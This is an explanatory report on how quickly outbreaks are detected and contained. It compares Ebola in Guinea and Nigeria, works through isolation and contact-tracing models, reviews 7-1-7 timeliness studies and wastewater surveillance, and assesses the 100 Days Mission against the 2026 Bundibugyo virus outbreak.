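Parts of the response were slow. Money arrived late, and the isolation ward opened late because too few health workers were willing to care for Ebola patients. The tracers also missed an infected contact, who flew from Lagos to Port Harcourt and back while ill, which led to a cluster of cases in Port Harcourt. The tracers contacted the other passengers more than 21 days after the flights. Luckily, none had fallen ill.

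### How much of the difference was speed

| | Guinea | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| First case | December 2013 | 20 July 2014 (arrival) |
| Time until identification or emergency response | About 12 weeks | 3 days |
| Known cases at that point | 49 | 1 |
| Total cases | 3,811 | 20 |
| Deaths | 2,543 | 8 |

Speed mattered because the number of contacts to trace grows with the number of cases. Nigeria followed about 45 contacts for each patient. At that rate, Guinea's 49 patients would have had about 2,200 contacts, and tracing them at Nigeria's staffing level would have taken about 370 people. By 8 August, when WHO declared an international emergency, there had been 1,779 cases in four countries. At the same rates, tracing all their contacts would have taken roughly 13,000 people.

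These figures also suggest that the late diagnosis explains only part of the disaster. Finding 370 tracers in a poor, remote region would have been hard in March but probably possible with foreign help. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026) note in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* that coordinated responses did not begin immediately even after the diagnosis. WHO took 138 days from its first announcement to declare an emergency, longer than Guinea had taken to identify the virus. The epidemic caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths in West Africa, nearly all of them after the diagnosis.

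Nigeria had advantages besides speed. Its doctors knew that Ebola was spreading nearby, whereas Guinea's had no warning. The virus arrived in one known person who went directly to a hospital, while in Guinea it had spread through villages and into the capital before anyone knew what to look for. A laboratory in Lagos could test for it. Above all, Nigeria had set up a polio emergency centre in October 2012, followed by seven at state level (*The role of polio emergency operations centers*), and it moved experienced people from polio to Ebola within days. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes how the government built its response on the polio programme. *Will Africa's future epidemic ride on forgotten lessons from the Ebola epidemic?* attributes Nigeria's success to fortunate circumstances as well as a fast and aggressive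 response.

Nigeria's response combined many independent observers with a temporary national command, so it doesn't settle the dispute over central control. Doctors at a private hospital raised the alarm, and Nigeria acted 16 days before WHO declared an emergency, without needing anyone's permission. Within the country, however, a single manager coordinated the response, and the government discouraged partners from working separately. That command was much weaker than a single guardian but more centralized than leaving each hospital to decide for itself.

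### When isolation can stop an outbreak

Isolation works well against Ebola because people rarely pass it on before they have symptoms. For other diseases, patients may already have infected several people by the time they feel ill. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out how much this matters. Their result depends on R and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, either because the symptoms have not started yet or because they never will. If health workers isolate a share ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, R falls to

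R × (1 − ε + ε × θ)

Patients who are not isolated, a share 1 − ε, infect as many people as before. The rest infect others only before their symptoms start. If isolation is perfect, ε is 1 and each patient infects R × θ people on average, so the outbreak ends only if θ is below 1/R.

If a disease has R = 3 and θ = 0.1, perfect isolation reduces R to 0.3 and the outbreak quickly dies out. Isolating 75% of patients is just enough, since it reduces R to 0.975. If θ is 0.45 instead, perfect isolation only reduces R to 1.35, so the outbreak keeps growing however promptly health workers isolate people once they have symptoms.

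Fraser and colleagues estimated R and θ for four diseases. The last column of the table is 1/θ, the value R must stay below for perfect isolation alone to succeed.

| Disease | R | θ | R must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 (Hong Kong) | Under 11% | 9 or more |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | Under 20% | 5 or more |
| Pandemic influenza | Under 21 | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | 1–5 | Over 80% | 1.25 or less |

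SARS, a severe lung disease that spread to several countries in 2003, was the easiest of the four to control. Its patients were most infectious several days after they fell ill, which left time to isolate them. Smallpox might need contact tracing as well as isolation. Even 90% effective isolation and quarantine would probably fail to control influenza.

These estimates assume no delay between symptoms and isolation. Fraser and colleagues handle a delay by counting all transmission before isolation as part of θ, so a slower response raises θ. Suppose that the disease with R = 3 and θ = 0.1 has the other 90% of its transmission spread evenly over the nine days after symptoms begin. Each day of delay then adds 0.3 to the remaining R. Isolation after two days leaves 0.9, and after three days 1.2, so health workers have a little over two days to isolate each patient if R is to stay below 1. The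 speed of the response decides the outcome in this case, but when θ is 0.45, responding faster to symptoms can't be enough, and defenders have to find people before they feel ill.

### Delays in tracing COVID-19 contacts

Contact tracing can do this. In the example with θ = 0.45, perfect isolation leaves an R of 1.35, so tracers would have to quarantine just over a quarter of newly infected people before they infect anyone else to bring R down to 1 (1 − 1/1.35 is 26%). If only 75% of patients isolated, the required share would rise to about 43%. Both targets are harder to meet than they sound, because contacts reached too late don't count.

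COVID-19 is close to this example. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate, based on 40 pairs of patients, that between a third and a half of transmission happened before symptoms. Even with R at about 3, isolating patients when their symptoms start would leave the outbreak between holding steady and growing by half in each generation.

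Suppose one person infects a colleague the day before feeling ill, takes a test the day after symptoms start, gets the result a day later and hears from a tracer the day after that. The tracer reaches the colleague four days after the infection. People with the original strain typically became infectious about three days after infection and felt ill after about five, so the colleague has already been infectious for a day. If the result had come back on the day of the test and the tracer had called that evening, the colleague would have been in quarantine before infecting anyone.

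Such short delays also mattered in models of the COVID-19 pandemic. In a simulation described in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, the delay from symptoms to isolation affected whether tracing could control an outbreak. With R above 2.5, tracing and isolation succeeded when less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms, a condition that COVID-19 was far from meeting. In *Five approaches to the suppression of SARS-CoV-2 without intensive social distancing*, the outcome of one testing strategy depended on how long results took and how long a test remained valid. The boundary between suppression and a large epidemic was sharp, so a small slowdown at the laboratory could make the strategy fail.

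*Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that R and θ are a useful rule of thumb but that the generation time matters too. When generations are short, traced contacts may have passed the disease on before anyone calls them. Phone apps can speed up tracing, though their uptake and success varied during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tracers can also look backwards for the person who infected a patient. In many diseases a small share of people cause most infections, so that person has often infected others too. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* argues for tracing in both directions, using a model in which 48% of transmission came before symptoms.

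Officials can also misread θ in the middle of an epidemic, because it rises when isolation improves. In the example with R = 3 and θ = 0.45, each patient infects 1.35 people before symptoms and 1.65 after. If isolation halves the number infected after symptoms, 62% of the remaining transmission comes before symptoms. Officials could then conclude that the virus had become harder to control, when the response had improved.

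### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, and colleagues at the nonprofit Resolve to Save Lives proposed the 7-1-7 target, under which countries detect an outbreak within 7 days, report it within 1 day and complete the early response within 7 more. Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* compares it to China's earlier 1-3-7 target for malaria and reports that more than 90 countries were using or piloting it by 2024–25. Earlier assessments had mostly covered whether a country had laboratories and surveillance systems, and gave little information about how fast it had dealt with its last outbreak.

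Timing starts when the first patient develops symptoms or, for a disease that is always present, when cases rise above a set level. Detection is the date anyone first records the event in any system, and notification is the date a responsible health authority learns of it. The early response consists of seven actions: sending investigators, assessing the risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, starting treatment and infection control in health facilities, starting protective measures in the community, informing the public and setting up coordination.

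A country can complete all seven early response actions while the outbreak is still growing, so the target covers only the first part of the detection-to-response latency. How much an outbreak grows during the target's 15 days also depends on the disease. Known Ebola cases in Guinea rose from one to 49 in about 85 days, doubling roughly every 15 days, so they would have doubled once in that time. Early COVID-19 cases doubled about every 3 days and would have grown about 32-fold.

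By these definitions, Guinea took 29 days to detect Ebola and reported it to the district the same day, but took at least 56 days to complete the response, since laboratory confirmation is one of the seven actions. Counting the health post's report as detection correctly places the longest delay in the response, though it may seem generous because officials thought the disease was cholera.

### Results from 41 outbreaks

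*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) covers 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Countries detected 22 of the events in time, reported 29 in time and completed the early response in time for 20. Eleven events (27%) met all three parts of the target. The median time was 6 days for detection, less than a day for reporting and 8 days for the early response.

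Results varied widely by disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola, met the full target. None of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases did, and their median response took 31 days, although health workers had known how to handle them for decades. In four out of five events, officials took the first action within a day of notification. The remaining actions, which usually needed more people and money, took longer.

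The causes of delay differed by stage. Most detection problems arose in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification was most often delayed because whoever detected the event did not tell the responsible authority. Responses were slow mainly because money was not available, laboratory results came late, or drugs, vaccines and protective equipment were in short supply. Bochner and colleagues report that a fund in Nigeria that officials could draw on immediately for investigations cut the median time to respond from 6 days to 2.

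The countries picked events that represented their main risks and had available records, and officials assessed their own performance. When a date for one of the seven actions was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which could make a response look faster than it was. The true share meeting the target may therefore be lower than 27%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two later studies, both covering January 2024 to June 2025, found higher success rates. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) examined Liberia after it adopted the target, and Watakulsin and colleagues did the same for Thailand.

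| | Five countries, 2018–22 | Liberia | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 41 | 134 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 72% | 85% |
| Reported within 1 day | 71% | 98% | 73% |
| Early response complete within 7 days | 49% | 59% | 83% |
| Met all three | 27% | 43% | 50% |

The three groups of events in the table differ too much to show steady progress. About three fifths of Liberia's events were mpox outbreaks. The share of its events meeting the full target went from 41% to 36% to 50% over three half-years, a change too small to rule out chance. Liberia also left out four events, mainly because laboratories lacked the materials to test for them promptly, and these would probably have missed the target.

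Money and logistics were again the main problems in Liberia, making up about two thirds of the obstacles to early response. Staff mentioned broken motorbikes and a lack of fuel. In Thailand, patients often waited before seeking care and agencies coordinated badly. None of the outbreaks in Thai hotels met the target. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026), which draws on both studies and three others, identifies late care-seeking as the most widespread cause of delay. Better laboratories and emergency centres do not directly reduce that delay.

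*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) covers 83 outbreaks in WHO's African region in 2024. The median time was 4 days for detection and 1 day from notification to the start of the response. The study counts an outbreak as detected when the first patient arrives at a health facility, whether or not anyone there recognises the disease. By that definition, the private hospital in Lagos detected Ebola on 20 July, while it was still treating the patient for malaria. Even counted this way, the one Marburg outbreak in the data, caused by a close relative of Ebola, took 18 days to detect.

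Outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases still get the slowest responses. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) found that 23% of them met the full target, against 40% of other outbreaks. In one of the successes, a measles outbreak in Liberia's Nimba County, health workers raised vaccination coverage from 74% to 97%, and the district then had a single case in the first ten months of 2025. Measles has an R of roughly 12 to 18, so the campaign raised coverage past the 92% to 94% needed to stop it spreading.

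Uganda is a better test of speed than Guinea and Nigeria, because it is one country at two times. In 2022 it took about six weeks to detect an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the species in West Africa, and the outbreak reached 164 confirmed and probable cases. *The geography of waiting* reports that 26 of 43 early patients had first gone to private clinics with poor links to the national surveillance system. Uganda detected another Ebola outbreak in 2025 within 10 days of its start and began responding within one day, according to Global Health NOW (2026), in an article from the target's sponsors. Ten days still misses the target, and reviewing its delays may not be the only reason Uganda improved. In *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, a study of 81 Ugandan outbreaks, the two best predictors of speed were frequent experience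 of similar outbreaks and the disease being a haemorrhagic fever, which people take more seriously and prepare for. It is hard to give this kind of experience to a country that has never had the disease, as Guinea had not.

Researchers are still working out how much meeting the target reduces deaths. Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target* cites a study as the first statistical evidence that faster detection leads to fewer cases and deaths and shorter outbreaks. Places that detect outbreaks quickly probably also have better hospitals, which makes the effect of speed hard to isolate.

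### Finding outbreaks in sewage

All of these systems depend on someone falling ill, going to a clinic and meeting a health worker who suspects the right disease. Wastewater monitoring avoids those steps because infected people shed genetic material from a pathogen into toilets, often before or without symptoms. One sample from a treatment plant covers everyone connected to it. The method dates from the 1960s, when researchers used it to look for polio, according to *Comparative Analysis of Viral Communities in Hospital, University and Urban Wastewater*.

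Most programmes test for particular pathogens with PCR, a technique that copies a chosen piece of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is sensitive, but testers have to know what to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software compares them with known organisms. In principle, it can detect a new virus that no laboratory has a test for.

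Pathogens are hard to detect in sewage because almost everything in it is harmless. In *Versatile wastewater monitoring of pathogens and antimicrobial resistance*, the gut bacterium *E. coli* made up about 1% of reads, while *Candida auris*, a dangerous fungus, made up between one in a million and one in ten million. At the lower figure, a laboratory would need 100 million reads to expect ten from the fungus. Respiratory viruses are even harder to detect because people shed less of them into sewage than they do gut bacteria, according to *What is the functional reach of wastewater surveillance for respiratory viruses*, a study by researchers in Louisville, Kentucky.

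The more a laboratory sequences, the smaller the outbreak it can detect. Suppose a new virus makes up one in ten million of the genetic fragments sequenced when 1% of a city is infected, and analysts need 100 viral fragments to be confident. They would have to sequence a billion fragments to detect the virus at that point, when a city of a million people would have 10,000 infections. Sequencing ten billion fragments would cost ten times as much but would detect the virus at 1,000 infections, a little over three doubling times earlier. For early COVID-19, that would be about ten days.

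Wastewater from aircraft is also worth sampling, since passengers bring infections from many countries. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (2025) modelled a worldwide network and found that typically a few dozen infected people had already travelled abroad when it first detected a new pathogen. That number was about the same wherever the outbreak began, but the outbreak at its source was larger the longer detection took. The model assumed that nobody at the source noticed the outbreak first, so a real one might be detected sooner. A few dozen exported cases is still within the range that Nigeria handled, so they might be contained if every receiving country responded as Nigeria did.

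The United States has had a national wastewater monitoring system since 2020, mainly to track known viruses. Monitoring elsewhere is mostly in cities, because it needs sewers that connect many homes. Sewage sampling would have missed the early cases in a village like Meliandou. The health post there reported the deaths on 24 January, and a laboratory test that week could have detected the virus about eight weeks before it was identified.

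## Vaccines in 100 days: COVID-19 and the Bundibugyo virus outbreak of 2026

Health workers in Nigeria stopped Ebola in 2014 without a vaccine, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. That approach fails against diseases such as COVID-19, which people often pass on before they feel ill. A vaccine can protect people no one has traced, but scientists have to develop and test it while the disease spreads, and factories have to make enough of it.

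In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, proposed developing new vaccines in 100 days. The G7 and G20 backed the idea, and the resulting 100 Days Mission also covers diagnostic tests and treatments. An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Ebola species that struck West Africa, has tested the mission since May 2026.

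### The 326 days to the first COVID-19 vaccine

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The United Kingdom authorized the vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer on 2 December, 326 days later by CEPI's count.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory and animal tests, making the first doses | 11 January – 23 April | 103 |
| First human trials, to check safety and choose a dose | 23 April – 27 July | 95 |
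| Efficacy trial, to see whether the vaccine prevents disease | 27 July – 18 November | 114 |
| Final review by the British regulator | 18 November – 2 December | 14 |

Design took very little of the first 103 days. Moderna, whose vaccine followed a few weeks later, designed it in 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on 16 March, 38 days before BioNTech did, but it had lost that lead by 27 July, when both companies began their efficacy trials. The United States authorized Moderna's vaccine on 18 December.

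An efficacy trial can't finish until enough of its volunteers have caught the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people, gave half a placebo, and waited until 170 had fallen ill with COVID-19. Of those, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. The trial finished in under four months partly because the virus was spreading quickly where the volunteers lived.

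The final review took two weeks because the regulator had been examining data since the autumn, as the companies produced them. Companies had also started making doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and governments carried much of the financial risk.

Dozens of teams worked on vaccines in parallel, and the date of the first authorization depended on the fastest team. Developing a vaccine is therefore close to a best-shot problem, like first detection, while vaccinating enough people is a total-effort problem.

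### How the mission would shorten each step

The two trial stages took a combined 209 days, so COVID-19 vaccines would have missed a 100-day target by more than three months even if laboratory work and regulatory review had taken no time. The mission therefore needs faster trials as well as faster laboratory work.

To shorten the laboratory stage, CEPI wants scientists to prepare vaccine designs for whole families of viruses in advance. COVID-19 vaccines benefited from such work because researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had learned a few years earlier how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. CEPI also supports "warm-ready" platforms. A platform is a vaccine technology that can be reused for a new virus with little more than a change of genetic sequence, so the factory process, quality checks and much of the safety record carry over.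 The Serum Institute of India used one to make doses against Rift Valley fever in 16 days in 2025.

Standing networks of hospitals and laboratories would shorten the trials, because they would have trained their staff and agreed on protocols, contracts and sample transport before an outbreak. If a vaccine platform has a long safety record, researchers may also need less time to choose a dose.

Regulators could reuse earlier evidence too. Moderna's Omicron update to its COVID-19 vaccine was approved in nine weeks, though it was a small change to a vaccine that many people had already received.

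The efficacy trial is the hardest step to fit into 100 days, because BioNTech and Pfizer's alone took 114. Regulators could instead authorize a vaccine based on the immune response it produces, if they know what level of antibodies predicts protection. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), a temporary body that supports the mission, reported in January 2026 that few such predictors are widely accepted. For an entirely new virus, nobody would know the right level at the start. Regulators could also authorize a vaccine for people at high risk and collect evidence of efficacy during vaccination, which means giving healthy people a product that may not work.

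### What the 100 days leave out

The mission counts a vaccine as ready when it has emergency authorization and manufacturers are prepared to produce it at scale. The 100 days start only once someone has identified the threat, and they don't include making the doses or getting them to people. They therefore cover most of the time needed to develop a countermeasure, but only part of the detection-to-response latency.

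A fast disease can do most of its damage within 100 days. At the early COVID-19 doubling time of 3 days, unchecked infections would double 33 times in that period, enough to turn one infection into more than eight billion, so the virus would run out of people to infect before the 100 days were over. A vaccine that arrived on schedule would therefore have come too late unless other measures, such as restrictions on contact or the air filtering discussed earlier, had slowed the epidemic in the meantime. At a doubling time of 10 days, infections would grow about a thousandfold in 100 days.

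*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated from officially reported deaths that COVID-19 vaccines saved 14.4 million lives in their first year. But the vaccines reached people very unevenly. Because of shortages, more than 40 countries had not vaccinated 20% of their people by the end of 2021, and more than 90 had not vaccinated 40%. Even 40% is well below the critical coverage of two thirds for R = 3.

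### How many deaths faster vaccines would have prevented

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what a vaccine within 100 days would have achieved by the end of 2021. Their model divides each country's population into people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered, and includes vaccination. It covers 180 countries and territories, but not China. For each one, they used excess deaths to infer how R, setting immunity aside, changed over time.

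They then reran the epidemics with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the genome. Each country began vaccinating 232 days earlier than it really had and continued at its actual pace, so countries that had waited months for doses still started months behind the others.

Two other choices strongly affect the estimates. The first is whether the world also invested in enough manufacturing to prevent shortages and in health systems able to vaccinate 40% of people in the first year. The second is how soon governments lifted restrictions once they had vaccinated enough people. The table gives the central estimates of deaths prevented, in millions.

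| Restrictions | Earlier vaccine only | Earlier vaccine, more manufacturing, better health systems |
|---|---|---|
| As in reality | 8.33 | 11.01 |
| Lifted early over six months, schools first | 7.12 | 10.30 |
| Lifted early within two months | 5.76 | 9.20 |

The 8.33 million deaths that earlier vaccination would have prevented are 57% of the excess deaths in the period, or about 36,000 for each day sooner. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of them and high-income countries for 1.33 million. Many poorer countries had vaccinated few people when the Delta variant spread in 2021, while rich countries had already prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could prevent. Earlier vaccination would have saved only 0.26 million lives in low-income countries, partly because their populations are small and young.

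Better manufacturing and health systems would have saved another 2.68 million lives if restrictions had stayed as they were, and another 3.44 million if governments had lifted them quickly. With the earlier vaccine alone, lifting restrictions quickly would have saved 2.57 million fewer lives than keeping them as they were. Faster development would therefore have saved the most lives, but how governments used it could have raised or lowered the total by about a third.

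Even the column for an earlier vaccine alone assumes that factories were also ready 232 days earlier. Companies spent much of 2020 building production lines and stockpiling doses, and without that preparation a country could not have vaccinated in April 2020 at the pace it reached the following winter. The estimate is therefore better read as the value of moving the entire vaccination campaign forward than as the value of faster laboratory work.

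Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how governments and the public would have behaved if they had known a vaccine was coming. Early vaccination might also have changed which variants evolved. They call the 11-million scenario unlikely, because countries with that much vaccine would probably have lifted restrictions sooner. CEPI paid for the study, but the researchers designed it independently. CEPI's *100 days to save eight million lives* (2024) took its title from the 8.33 million estimate, which assumes that no government relaxed its restrictions early. Gregory Barnsley stressed in comments published by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) that the mission involves more than developing vaccines faster.

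### Readiness in January 2026

In its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report*, published in January 2026, IPPS judged that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines were the strongest area and treatments the weakest, with few treatment candidates beyond the earliest trials and several programmes closing. Excluding COVID-19, only one of the vaccines and treatments IPPS had tracked from one year to the next, an mpox vaccine for children, had moved into the final stage of trials.

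Research funding for COVID-19 also fell by 18% in 2024, and funding for the other priority diseases that IPPS had tracked fell by 29%. Spending tends to follow outbreaks, so it comes too late to prepare for them. H5N1 bird flu had been infecting cattle and occasionally people, yet it received only about $50 million.

The mission also relied heavily on one government. In 2024 the United States provided practically all the research money for Marburg virus and MERS, 86% for Ebola, 55% for COVID-19 and 37% for mpox. In 2025 it cancelled 22 mRNA projects worth up to $500 million on paper and dismantled its aid agency USAID, which had promised CEPI $150 million over three years. Britain, France and Germany also announced cuts. IPPS found no other government filling the gap.

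This is free riding of the kind Varian described, since every country benefits from a vaccine that one country pays for. Many separate laboratories and companies do the work, but most of them depended on the same funder, so its withdrawal weakened many defenders at once. A single guardian with its own budget would avoid the free riding, but every programme would depend on that guardian's decisions in the same way.

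IPPS also warned that the arrangements for starting an emergency response quickly had seen little testing. They got a serious test four months later.

### How Bundibugyo virus went unnoticed

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus on 15 May 2026. The virus spreads the same way as other forms of Ebola. Its two earlier known outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and the DRC in 2012, killed 30% to 50% of patients. The 2012 outbreak had only 59 cases, so companies had little prospect of selling a vaccine, and nobody had finished developing one.

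According to WHO (2026), the first patient known at that time was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May WHO heard of an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the eastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. Investigators went there on 13 May. A laboratory in the provincial capital, Bunia, tested 20 samples with the standard rapid test for Ebola, and all were negative because that test looks for the more common species and misses Bundibugyo. The national laboratory in Kinshasa, on the other side of the country, then examined the samples and identified the virus on 15 May.

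IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) describes this as a critical gap in detection. It is a real example of the problem raised earlier, that observers who use the same test miss the same cases.

By these dates, the DRC missed two parts of the 7-1-7 target. Detection took 11 days instead of 7, and the early response, which includes laboratory confirmation, took at least 10 days instead of 7. The DRC may have met the one-day limit for reporting.

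The true delay was probably much longer. In Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026), WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, said that genetic sequencing pointed to a start as early as February and that clinics may have mistaken early cases for malaria or typhoid. The outbreak's growth rate also suggests a February start. Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues (2026), in *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026*, estimated an early doubling time of about 10 days. At that rate, growing from one case to the 246 suspected cases the DRC had when it declared the outbreak takes about eight doublings, or 80 days, which puts the first case in late February. This is only a rough check, because some suspected cases were probably other diseases and some real cases went uncounted. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have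 Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) reported in September that the starting date was still in dispute.

If the outbreak started in late February, detection took about ten weeks. CEPI's August review put the delay before the first report to WHO at under two weeks, compared with three months in West Africa, but that improvement holds only if the patient in April was the first case.

The number of contacts had also grown beyond what tracers could handle. Health workers had listed 65 contacts by 15 May, but at Nigeria's rate of about 45 per patient, 246 patients would have had about 11,000. Armed conflict kept teams out of some areas, and several people on the list fell ill and died before anyone isolated them.

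Uganda faced the same virus, also without a vaccine, and contained it. A private Ugandan hospital admitted a man from the DRC on 11 May and took a sample that day, and a laboratory identified Bundibugyo four days later. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported that Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. Uganda had fewer cases to trace than the DRC, no comparable conflict in the affected area, and recent experience of Ebola. Still, the contrast between the two countries suggests that early detection helped more than any vaccine then in development, as it had in Nigeria.

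### Where the vaccines stood on day 100

Officials acted quickly once the laboratory had identified the virus. The DRC declared the outbreak the same day, and WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, which started the 100-day clock. In 2014 WHO had taken months to do the same.

Within three days, CEPI activated six standing networks covering areas such as laboratory testing, manufacturing, trials and regulation. By 1 June it had agreed to fund three vaccine candidates, and it paid Moderna to make doses for large trials while the first small trials were still running. The Serum Institute made trial doses of a vaccine from Oxford University within two weeks of receiving the materials.

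Day 100 was 25 August. The table uses IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026) to compare the goals with what was available.

| | Goal for day 100 | Situation on 25 August |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Accurate, rapid tests approved for use at the point of care | Three tests on WHO's emergency list; six simpler tests awaiting evaluation |
| Treatments | A first treatment authorized | Two antiviral drugs in a trial with 200 patients |
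| Vaccines | Authorized and ready for production at scale | Two candidates in first human trials |

The treatment trial started and recruited faster than any earlier randomized trial for Ebola. Tests came closest to the goal. However, the listed tests did not fully solve the problem that had delayed detection, because remote areas still needed a test that local clinics could run.

Bundibugyo vaccines reached human trials quickly. Oxford's had reached its first volunteers by 23 July (Gavi, *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials*, 2026), at most 69 days after the laboratory identified the virus. Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine, which uses the same platform, had taken 103 days. Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine took 81 days, compared with 65 for its COVID-19 vaccine.

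Five years of preparation had made the laboratory work faster, but efficacy testing of the leading vaccine candidate began no sooner than it had for COVID-19. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the Oxford vaccine entered efficacy testing on 30 November, 199 days after the virus was identified. BioNTech and Pfizer had started theirs 198 days after scientists published the COVID-19 genome.

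The Serum Institute could make doses in two weeks, but on day 100 the protocol for the efficacy trial was still in development and had not been submitted for ethical and regulatory approval, and the partners were still forming their consortium. Laboratories had samples from survivors and the means to test them but lacked the agreements to move the samples across borders. CEPI described such obstacles as "as much governance as logistics". Its deputy head, Aurélia Nguyen, said in CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that the mission "isn't yet fully operational for every threat".

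### Ervebo and the time it takes to decide

With another vaccine, Ervebo, we can separate the time spent deciding and organizing from the time spent on science. Ervebo is licensed for the Ebola species that struck West Africa, and a stockpile existed, so no time was needed to design or manufacture it. But nobody knew whether it would protect people against Bundibugyo.

WHO's advisory group decided in May not to give Ervebo priority. It reversed that position after its meeting on 31 July, when new data pointed to possible cross-protection. Health workers who had received Ervebo in an earlier outbreak and then caught Bundibugyo appeared to have milder illness, but this evidence is weak because it comes from only a handful of survivors. In August, a separate review by an expert group at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) found no reliable evidence of protection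 but recommended a trial and doses for frontline workers. The international stockpile released 70,000 doses, including 20,000 for the trial.

Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) dates the first vaccination to 26 October, day 162 of the clock. The advisers took 75 days to recommend the trial and the organizers took another 87 to start it, so this vaccine also missed the 100-day mark, even though it was already in a freezer.

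The advisers' caution was defensible. If Ervebo doesn't work against Bundibugyo, people may take more risks after receiving it, and the trial will have used scarce staff and doses. But the epidemic kept growing while the advisers waited for better evidence, so if the vaccine does work, people will have died because of the delay.

Many organizations share control of the trial, which is called Tumaini. As CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) explains, the DRC's national biomedical institute and the University of Antwerp lead it, while the incident manager from the country's health ministry chairs its steering committee. WHO gives scientific advice, CEPI provides most of the money and expertise, and Médecins Sans Frontières helps carry it out with its own funds. The DRC's regulator has to approve each vaccine. WHO's experts recommended on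 4 November that the trial add Oxford's vaccine, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026), and the first participant received it 26 days later.

This arrangement is decentralized in a different way from vaccine development. Several developers can work in parallel, and only one needs to succeed. But the trial can't go ahead until several bodies have each agreed, so the slowest one determines the pace, as in a weakest-link problem, and adding more bodies can only lengthen the process.

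Although a central authority could have taken all these decisions at once, WHO's advisory group was the most central body in the process, and its judgment in May contributed to the delay. Settling the protocol, the contracts and most of the approvals before an outbreak would be a faster remedy and would need no new authority. CEPI recommends doing this for the agreements on samples. This is hardening applied to decisions, and it works only if the people preparing have thought of the right kind of threat. The DRC had dealt with 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks, but there was no ready-made trial for Bundibugyo.

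A shortage of money also slowed the work. According to CEPI's review, by 24 August donors had paid out $333 million of the $518 million that African countries needed for the response. CEPI warned that the efficacy trials would start late without more funding. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, had set aside up to $40 million so that manufacturers could invest before they knew whether a vaccine worked.

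### How large the outbreak grew

WHO (2026) counted 85 confirmed cases on 21 May, two of them in Uganda. By 26 August, the day after the 100 days ended, the DRC alone had 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths (WHO, 2026). The latest count in WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), for 2 December, is 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces. Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) describes the outbreak as the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the one in West Africa.

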